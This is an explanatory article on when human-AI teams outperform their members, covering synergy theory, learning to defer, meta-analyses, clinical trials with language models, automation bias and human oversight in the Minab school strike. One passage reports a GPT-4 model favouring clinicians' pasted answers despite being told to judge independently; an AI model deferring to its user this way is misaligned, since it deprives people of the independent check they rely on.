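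Clinicians also differed in how well they chose when to hold firm against the AI. The knee radiologists were right in 44% of all disagreements and in 46% of those where they held firm, so they did hardly better than if they had held firm at random. The corresponding figures were 52% and 83% in the spinal study, and 58% and 79% in the colorectal study. Those two studies used a real AI system, and the other five simulated one. Perhaps a real system's mistakes have causes that an expert can see in the image, while simulated mistakes may not. This is a guess from seven studies, and the spinal study had only seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays.

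A team can beat its better member without always using advice well. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians whose first answer was wrong rejected the AI's correct answer 345 times and accepted it 174 times. The team still outscored both the AI alone and the clinicians alone, the latter by about a point, because the clinicians were right in most of the cases where they kept their own answer.

### Knowing where each member is strong

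Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study what good choosing requires by sorting cases into kinds, such as sharp and blurred scans. On each kind the person has an average error h and the machine an average error a. The person gives their own view a weight w between 0 and 1, and the team's error on that kind is (1 − w)a + wh. Averaging over all cases, their condition for synergy amounts to

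team error = A + W(H − A) − Cov(w, a − h)

A and H are the machine's and the person's overall errors, and W is the average weight given to the person's judgement. The covariance is large when people trust themselves most on the kinds of case where they do better than the machine. If the machine is better overall, W(H − A) is the error added by giving weight to the person, and the covariance is the error removed by giving that weight in the right cases. Synergy requires the covariance to exceed W(H − A).

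In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while the algorithm is off by 0.50. There are two equally common kinds of patient.

| Doctor's error, kind 1 / kind 2 | Algorithm's error, kind 1 / kind 2 | Weight on the doctor, kind 1 / kind 2 | Team's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.53 |
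| 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.45 |

The loss is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 in every row. In the top row, the doctors trust themselves on the wrong patients, and the team does worse than either member alone. In the middle row, they trust themselves on the right patients, but the gain of 0.10 is smaller than the loss. In the bottom row, the performance gap between the doctor and the algorithm varies more between the two kinds of patient, so the gain rises to 0.175 and the team beats the algorithm.

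Donahue and colleagues prove that synergy is impossible if each member's error is the same on every kind of case, if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind, or if the weight given to each member never changes. A doctor who always averages her estimate with the AI's therefore can't achieve synergy. The proofs assume that the team's error on each kind of case lies between its members' errors, so they don't cover the house valuation, where two opposite mistakes cancelled out.

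A team can beat its better member even when both find the same cases hard. Donahue and colleagues give a version of the example in which doctor and algorithm both do worse on kind 1, and the team still reaches 0.45. But in their model, a team with synergy can't improve on the unaided doctor for every kind of case. In the bottom row, the error for kind 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when the doctor starts using the algorithm. In practice the kinds may correspond to sex or ethnicity.

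### Why confidence isn't enough

People seldom know which kinds of case each member is good at, so a natural rule is to follow whoever is more confident. This can fail even when both members judge their own confidence perfectly. Consider 15 invented patients and a doctor and a program that each state the probability of disease:

- For nine patients both say 90%, and all nine have the disease.
- For four patients both say 40%, and two have the disease.
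- For one patient the doctor says 90% and the program 40%. For another it is the other way round. Neither has the disease.

The doctor gives ten patients a 90% chance of being ill, and nine of them are. The doctor gives the other five a 40% chance, and two are ill. The program's totals are the same, so both are calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities match how often patients are ill. Each alone classifies 12 of the 15 patients correctly. A team that follows the more confident member gets 11 right, because that member is wrong both times the two disagree. Averaging the two probabilities also gives 11.

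Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem affects every fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same member, it does worse than the worst member in some situation. The rule can safely depart from that member only when the other is completely certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because a probability that is accurate over all cases may be far off in the cases where the members disagree. The only arrangement guaranteed to avoid the problem is therefore to put one member in charge and let the other step in only for obvious errors, which is roughly Meehl's advice about broken legs.

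The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every possible situation, so a particular team may still do well for years with a rule that would fail elsewhere. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that a person who used the AI's advice perfectly could never do worse for having it. This is consistent with the theorem because the ideal person in that model knows how much the AI's information overlaps with their own and discounts the overlap. Peng and colleagues assume that nobody knows the overlap, and conclude that a team needs either independent errors or records of how both members did on the same cases.

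### Errors in common

Assuming that team members make errors independently simplifies a worked example, but it is a poor assumption for real teams. If the raters in the study by Shi and colleagues had made errors independently of Sonnet, they would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 22% of the questions. The actual figure was 12.7%, so shared errors reduced the potential gain from combining the raters with Sonnet by about two fifths.

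Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this overlap with 145 people and five image-recognition programs, all labelling the same deliberately distorted photographs. They estimated how strongly the scores behind two members' answers were correlated. The correlation was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs, and only about 0.4 for a person and a program. A mixed pair could therefore beat two people or two programs even when one of its members was somewhat weaker, but only if their accuracies were close. The permitted gap would be limited even with no correlation at all. Beating a single program is easier than beating two, so synergy in the usual sense probably allows a wider gap in accuracy.

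Steyvers and colleagues used a statistical model, not a person, to combine the answers. On the most distorted images, combining the answers alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when the model also used how confident the person and the program were and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse. This gain is consistent with Peng and colleagues' theorem because the model had learned from images with known answers how the person's and the program's judgements were related.

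These programs are old, but Shi and colleagues found something similar with recent models. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model. So on these questions, a person was a more useful partner for an AI than a second AI.

The overlap can grow once the two start working together. In one arrangement Shi and colleagues tried, Gemini split each question into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the raters. The raters' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong on its own fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. That cut the room for gain from about 13% of all questions to about 8%. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, but it suggests that measuring only augmentation can mislead, because the raters became more accurate overall while becoming less useful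 as a check on Gemini.

### Learning to defer

A system can decide when to ask a person, rather than leaving people to decide when to override it. This is called learning to defer. In its basic form, the system estimates how likely it and the person each are to be right on a given case, and hands the case over when the person's chance is higher. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) traces the idea to work from the 1950s on programs that decline to answer when the answer is too uncertain. Those programs took no account of who would answer instead. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), David Madras and colleagues took that person into account in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 how to train the predictor and the hand-over rule together.

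A person can add some value to a 99% accurate AI through deferral, in which the AI passes its doubtful cases to the person. Suppose the AI makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and eight of them fall among 20 cases that it can identify as doubtful. If a person takes those 20 and gets 80% right, they make four errors. With the AI's other two, the total drops from ten to six, and the person reviews only 2% of the cases. The example is generous, since cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too.

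The rule for handing cases to the person must use records of the person's performance as well as the machine's confidence. The simplest version hands over every case where the machine's confidence falls below a set level. It can fail when the person is good only at certain kinds of case or when the cases change over time.

Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between the raters' answer and the AI's, across 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence signal. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the teams averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Always choosing the right answer when either source had it would have scored more than ten points above that source. The confidence signals only weakly indicated which answer was right. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 73% of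 the time, and Gemini did so 68% of the time. Agreement among the human raters was higher for the right answer 64% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

Handing over the whole case to one member also wastes what the other knew. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a medical example in which the system reads a patient's vital signs and can narrow the answer to two possibilities out of four. The right one depends on the patient's history, which has to come from the doctor. A system that asks the doctor for the history and then answers is always right in this example, and does better than even the best possible deferral rule.

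## What experiments find about human-AI teams

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out how well people combine their judgement with an AI's. They included experiments that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same task. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, describing 106 experiments. These yielded 370 comparisons because many experiments tested several versions of the AI or scored the work in more than one way.

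### The average team

For each comparison, the researchers took the average score of the people and of the AI and used the higher one as the baseline. They then calculated

g = (team's average − baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and dividing by it lets researchers pool a task scored in per cent with one scored in dollars. A g of 0.5 means the team is half a standard deviation ahead.

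On average, the teams did worse than the baseline (g = −0.23), so they did not achieve synergy. They did achieve augmentation, because they did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI help outscored about 74% of people working alone.

| Comparisons | g against the better member | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
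| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows agree with the clinical studies in which teams did best only where the clinicians were at least as good as the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after getting the AI's advice, so the table mostly describes how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's.

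The gain on creation tasks comes from 34 comparisons and could be zero, though its difference from the result on decision tasks is unlikely to be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a document or making an image combines a part that needs insight with a lot of routine work, so each partner has something to do. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to each partner in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

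The average is a poor guide to how any one team will perform, because about 98% of the variation among the results comes from real differences between experiments, not sampling noise. The baseline is also a bit strict, because the higher of two noisy scores was probably somewhat inflated by luck, and a hospital choosing between a doctor and a program doesn't know in advance which will do better.

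### The same test with generative AI

Most of the systems in that analysis were older kinds of AI, built to classify or predict. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), limited to generative AI, which covers language models and image generators. AI agents did nearly the whole job, searching for papers, screening them, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, and an agent built on a rival company's model checked another 30. That agent found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size.

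The update covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams outperformed people working alone by g = 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The estimated shortfall is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the intervals overlap, and the estimate falls to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. It is safer to conclude only that better models have not eliminated the shortfall.

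Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so only those can be used to test for synergy. Smaller experiments also reported bigger gains over people alone. This pattern often means that small experiments with weak results went unpublished, so the true gain may be below 0.53.

Synergy was higher where people and AI handled different parts of the task, which supports the hunch from the three early experiments. The researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and they warn that an arrangement may look good because of some other feature shared by the experiments that used it.

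### People who never learn the answer

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the first analysis to see whether participants had any chance to learn when to trust the AI, and found that they mostly had none. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback afterwards on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback.

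| Condition | Comparisons | g against the better member | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no difference on average. Berger and colleagues' figures suggest that this average combined two opposite effects. An explanation may help people who can check over time whether the AI's reasons tend to accompany correct answers, and mislead people who can't.

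The evidence on feedback is thin because none of the 74 studies varied it deliberately. The comparison is therefore between different experiments, and the effects estimated with feedback could all be zero. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback. In three studies with data on every trial, they found that participants learned to side with a better AI when the task offered useful clues. This learning narrows the team's shortfall against the AI alone, but to outperform the AI, people would also need to spot its mistakes.

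Given the re-analysis, part of the −0.23 shortfall probably comes from the laboratory set-up and not from human-AI teams in general. But many real jobs resemble that set-up. A radiologist who clears a mammogram, for example, may learn a year or two later that the woman had cancer, or may never find out.

### A team that worked

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found synergy in a task that gives people feedback as they work. Sixty-nine participants in a classroom experiment managed the stock of one product at a time in a computer game. In each period they placed an order and saw how much customers wanted. They earned a profit on each sale and paid to store whatever was left. Shipments could arrive late, and in one game some never arrived.

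The researchers used a standard formula from operations research, the mathematics of running businesses, to calculate a suggested order each time. They then added a language model, a person or both. Each participant played three games, each under a different arrangement, in a random sequence.

| Who places the order | Average score (rescaled profit) |
| --- | --- |
| The formula | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the formula's advice | 0.466 |
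| A language model that sees the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who sees the language model's advice and reasoning | 0.534 |

The last team beat the better of the person and the model by 10.2%. The "person alone" had the formula's help, which if anything makes the result more impressive, since few people would do better without it.

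Such a gain can arise without anyone benefiting from teamwork. If weak players copy the model and strong ones ignore it, the team average can exceed both the average solo score and the model's, although no individual has beaten both their own solo score and the model's. Baek and colleagues couldn't check this directly because nobody played the same game twice, so they derived a minimum for the share of people who gained from working with the model. For any score t, let A be the share of people for whom the better of their own solo score and the model's is at most t, and let B be the share of team scores that are at most t. Then at least A − B of the people must have gained. For example, if the better of the two scores is at most t for 70% of people, but only 10% of team scores are that low, at least 60% of people gained.

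With t set where the gap is widest, the minimum was 60%, 30% and 36% in the three games. The lower two figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each group had only about 23 people, and searching for the widest gap between two small groups finds one even when the groups don't really differ. Measured by average gain per person, only the first game showed a clear benefit. In the second, where the model did well by itself, the estimate was slightly negative.

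The participants' corrections were sensible. In the game with lost shipments, the formula kept counting missing orders as stock on its way, and the model sometimes missed this. People noticed and ordered more. In a game about blazers, they ordered less than the model in summer and more as autumn approached. The model can do the same kind of reasoning, and Baek and colleagues describe people and the model as similar thinkers whose mistakes don't fully overlap.

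This experiment met nearly all of the theory's conditions. The person and the model were close in skill (0.466 and 0.482), their errors differed, and each period showed what demand had been. A stronger model might notice the missing shipments unaided. The weak result for occasional guidance also matters because many people now direct AI agents in much that way, though Baek and colleagues caution that a better model or more frequent guidance could change the result.

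### Doctors with language models

Medicine has produced the most careful trials of people working with language models, and several also scored the model by itself. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* describes an early trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases based on real patients. Half could use ChatGPT Plus, and half used the ordinary reference sites. The two groups scored about the same, and ChatGPT alone scored far higher than either.

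Later trials tested AI help designed to be easier to use. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own diagnosis with the clinician's, set out where they agreed and disagreed, and comment on both. Seventy physicians used it either before or after forming their own view. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 clinicians difficult kidney cases with no answers to choose from. One group wrote down a diagnosis, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise it. The other group had no AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions, look at the answer and sources offered by the CORA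 system, and answer again.

| Trial | Clinicians alone | With AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UVA Health, ChatGPT Plus | 74% | 76% | 92% | 14% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |

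The last column shows how much of the gap between clinicians and AI the AI's help closed. No team reached 100%, so none achieved synergy, although the teams' shortfall in the trial by Everett and colleagues could be due to chance. The AI's score is 90% in that paper's abstract but 87% in its results, and either figure is based on only 30 answers.

The dermatology trial is the easiest to analyze because the paper reports enough counts to work out the reliance patterns. The AI, CORA, was right in 644 of 736 decisions. In 31 decisions, the physicians kept a right answer when CORA was wrong. In 61, they ended with a wrong answer although CORA's suggestion was right, and in another six they abandoned a right answer that CORA had agreed with. The team therefore made 36 fewer right decisions than CORA alone (31 − 61 − 6 = −36). If the physicians had always chosen correctly between their own answer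 and CORA's, they would have reached 94% accuracy.

In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the clinician's first answer was wrong, and the clinicians accepted its correction in 85 of them. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is recognising a good suggestion, not the model. The comparison with the control group overstates the AI's benefit, though, because that group had no reference sources, which a doctor at work would have. The rise in accuracy within the AI group, from 25% before help to 58% after it, does too, because clinicians who worked without AI scored 37%. Perhaps people don't try as hard the first time when they know that help is coming.

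In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians held whole consultations instead of reading a finished summary, and reached a correct diagnosis in 65% of them unaided and 75% with AI. Training may matter as much as the software. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians first took an AI literacy course, and those with the model then scored 71%, compared with 43% for those without.

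### Patients instead of test cases

A better diagnosis helps only if it changes what happens to the patient. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested how a language model built into the patient record affected patients at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. The staff there are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The researchers randomised 103 of them to work with or without the model and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days.

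The officers with AI wrote better notes, and expert reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But treatment failed in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients seen without AI. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so a trial this large could still miss a modest benefit. The researchers estimate about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, though the true difference could be zero.

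An earlier study of the same tool at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is compatible with the later finding, which counts patients who did badly rather than mistakes in their care. The earlier team stressed that its results depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool.

The later trial suggests that many officers didn't take the advice. Reviewers looked at 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 918 safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. In 716 cases, the reviewers thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Under-reliance was evidently common, although the reviewers were reading notes afterwards and didn't have patients waiting.

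### Letting the AI direct attention

In all of these trials the AI gave advice and the person decided what to do with it. The Swedish mammography trial by Gommers and colleagues partly reversed these roles, because the software determined how many radiologists read each scan. It scored every scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

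According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, the radiologists' reading load fell by 44% while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so a better test is the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that screening missed. HealthDay (2026) gives this rate as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the AI arrangement was no worse.

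It is uncertain how far this carries over to other countries. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025, reports that only one randomised trial had shown higher detection, and that trial tested one system in one country. The review estimates the average accuracy of such software at about 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with a predicted range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting.

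Part of the appeal of this design is that nobody has to judge, scan by scan, whether to overrule the software on how closely to look. The radiologists still read every scan and decide on each one. They also saw the software's marks, so the trial can't separate the effect of dividing their attention this way from that of the software's advice.

### What raises or lowers a team's score

Designers often ask people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's, to keep it from swaying them. The evidence that this improves results is mixed. In the kidney trial, which did this, only one of 69 right first answers turned wrong after a wrong suggestion. But Everett and colleagues compared answering first with seeing the AI first and found no overall difference, and on the final diagnosis and next steps the physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better. The physicians who answered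 first pasted their answers into the chat. Judging by the transcripts, the model seems to have favoured those answers, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently, so it may not have given an independent second opinion.

Evidence attached to AI advice can make people more likely to accept the advice both when it is right and when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians who found a source convincing switched 77% of the time, compared with 34% for the others. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, 23 of 25 physicians kept their answer if no source seemed to support CORA's, but only 8 of 23 did if one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged the sources, so those already doubting their own answer may have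 been more likely to see support. Still, the result fits the finding about explanations without feedback, because readers who can't check a plausible reason tend to accept it.

Another approach is to offer advice only in some cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a meeting report, describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and his team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but its advice did not improve their performance on average because they gave it too little weight. The advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases where it is confident and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

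Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, who study how to design algorithmic advice, give another reason to withhold some of it. People may feel worse about a mistake if they went against a recommendation than if they had none, so they can follow advice too readily just because it is there. McLaughlin and Spiess think designers should model how people respond to a recommendation as well as whether it is accurate. The German screening software already works selectively, since only about 1.5% of scans score high enough to trigger its alert.

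Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and others of sales forecasts at four companies, which found that accuracy tended to fall when staff made small changes to the computer's forecast and rise when they made large ones. A plausible reason is that people tinker out of habit but make a big change only when they know something specific, such as a promotion planned for next month. A company could ask staff to give a reason before they change a forecast, which would discourage tinkering and take little effort when there is real news.

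### When the AI is far ahead

AI improves people's performance even when it is much better than they are, and the improvement grows with the gap. In the first meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it outperformed them (g = 0.74), and the 2026 update shows the same pattern. People who are further behind the AI have more to gain just by copying it.

Synergy mostly disappears when the AI is well ahead of the people it works with. The inventory team achieved it with an AI about as good as its human members. The medical teams worked with AI that was 12 to 40 points ahead of them, and all of them scored below it. The size of the AI's lead doesn't explain how far below it they scored, and how they received its help seems to have mattered more. The kidney clinicians, who were 40 points behind, closed about half the gap, while the ChatGPT Plus group, 18 points behind, closed a seventh of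 it.

Some design advice depends on how much better the AI is than the person. Protecting people from bad suggestions matters a lot when the AI is often wrong. In the kidney trial, one clinician changed a right answer to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion, while 93 wrong answers stayed wrong despite a right suggestion. With an AI that much stronger, measures that make people more sceptical would probably have lowered the score. Feedback should still help, but mainly by teaching people to defer sooner. Dividing the cases between people and the AI, as in learning to defer, is most likely to keep human judgement useful.

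The models in these trials are now old, and newer ones probably have a larger lead on written cases. But written cases also favour the models, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which found that the models beat humans in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Some of the gap in the table therefore reflects skill at reading a good summary, which a person still has to produce in an ordinary clinic.

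## When the person in the loop really decides

In most experiments on human-AI teams, a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision, and the researchers score whether that decision was right. The score doesn't show whether the person decided anything, since someone who accepts all the advice of a good machine will be right most of the time.

### A test of real influence

A person has real influence on an outcome if a different judgement from them would have changed it, and if they had the information, time, competence and authority to form that judgement. A radiologist who may reject any alert but has four seconds per scan can change the result, but has too little time to form a judgement. One who studies a scan for ten minutes still has no influence if nobody opens the report.

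Suppose three people check a machine's decisions on benefit claims. A clerk approves everything. An expert reads every file and agrees with the machine all month, because the machine has made no mistakes. A third reviewer rejects one decision in ten at random. If the office only counts rejections, the clerk and the expert look the same and the random reviewer looks the most careful. The office would learn more by planting some decisions that it knows are wrong, much as airport security projects images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

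| Reviewer | Rejections among 1,000 correct decisions | Rejections among 20 planted errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk | 0 | 0 |
| Expert | 0 | 17 |
| Random reviewer | 100 | 2 |

The expert has real influence but had no reason to use it. The random reviewer changes many outcomes without judging the claims. If the machine is right on 99% of yes-or-no decisions, this reviewer would lower accuracy to about 89%.

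The clerk is harder to classify, because the answer depends on why they approve everything. If the office allows 20 seconds per claim, or punishes clerks who reject too many, the clerk couldn't have judged otherwise and has no real influence. If the clerk has the full file, an hour and the power to refuse, but doesn't bother to read, they have influence but don't use it. Either clerk would miss all 20 planted errors, so the office also has to look at working conditions to tell them apart.

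Unless errors are planted among the cases, a reviewer's record of always agreeing with the machine is weak evidence that they would catch a mistake. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases on average, a reviewer who handles 500 has about a 61% chance of never seeing one.

Debates about autonomous weapons use a related idea, "meaningful human control". In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential definition with two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

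Neither condition requires a person to be involved in every case. Vara's autonomous triage might satisfy both, although no radiologist has any influence on the scans it clears. The definition also draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which a person can control an action without having been able to bring about a different result. Suppose a doctor orders a drug, and the hospital's software would have switched her order to that drug if she had picked another. By their theory she may well be responsible for the choice, but she had no real influence on what the patient received. So meaningful human control is probably the better standard for a whole system, and real influence the better one for checking a claim that a particular person decided.

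### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

People can have everything they need to have real influence on a decision and still not use that influence. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence, including what people can see for themselves. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

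Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose a broader term, "cognitive surrender", for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with using a calculator to do a sum, where the person is still thinking about the problem. The two Wharton researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people.

Participants attempted seven puzzles that tend to bring a tempting wrong answer to mind quickly. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could choose to consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short justification each time.

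The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The rest opened theirs on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42% | 69% | 31% |
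| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The 80% follow rate makes over-reliance look worse than it was. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, so many who followed it would have been wrong anyway. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell by 14 points across all puzzles, and people opened it on 53% of them. If it had no effect on those who left it closed, it led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations. That is still a lot, but only a third of what the follow rate suggests.

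Trusting the chatbot wasn't foolish either. Chatbots usually get puzzles like these right, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Even when the chatbot was wrong about half the time, participants who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it. More worryingly, their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, and it didn't fall reliably in people who had received more wrong answers.

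In the second experiment, with 485 people, about half had 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. It didn't clearly make people more deferential. They followed wrong advice 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. Perhaps there was little room for deference to rise, and typing a question used up some of the 30 seconds. But the result suggests that hurry does harm mainly by making people's own answers worse, which leaves them with less reason to object to wrong advice.

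In the third experiment, 450 people took part online. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and also followed right advice a little more often. So they became more discerning, not just more sceptical, which fits what Berger and colleagues found about feedback. The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it is unclear which helped. Even these participants solved far fewer puzzles when the chatbot was wrong than they did without it.

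Whether cognitive surrender differs from automation bias is less clear. Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns particular errors, whereas in surrender people stop deliberating altogether. But they recorded answers and confidence, and someone who reads the chatbot's justification carefully and is convinced gives the same answer as someone who never thought about it. The finding that people accept wrong answers is solid, but the explanation of what they are thinking when they do so is partly a guess.

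### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and fired on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. American staff used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges intelligence from many sources and helps to select and rank targets.

Staff assessed the targets over the preceding days, with many people working in parallel, so that figure is not the time available for human review, as people often assume. But the work was fast. Drawing up lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and much of that work now took several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). How long a reviewer spent on each target is unknown because the Pentagon has not released its inquiry.

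One of the targets was an elementary school in the town of Minab, where two American missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and that the main intelligence database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images had shown separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a soccer pitch by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019, they said, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

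People then reviewed it, as they do all targets. Reviewers usually include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. Nobody from the team that assesses risks to civilians looked at the site. Staff cuts had reduced that team at the responsible command from ten people to one, and planners had chosen not to involve it.

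Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may be true of every target on the list, but the reviewers at Minab didn't meet the test of real influence. They had the authority to stop the strike and presumably the competence, but lacked a crucial piece of information and probably the time to look for it. The analyst of 2019 had the right information and formed the right judgement, but had no way to affect the outcome. The strike also fails the tracking condition for meaningful human control, since the process didn't respond to the fact that mattered most.

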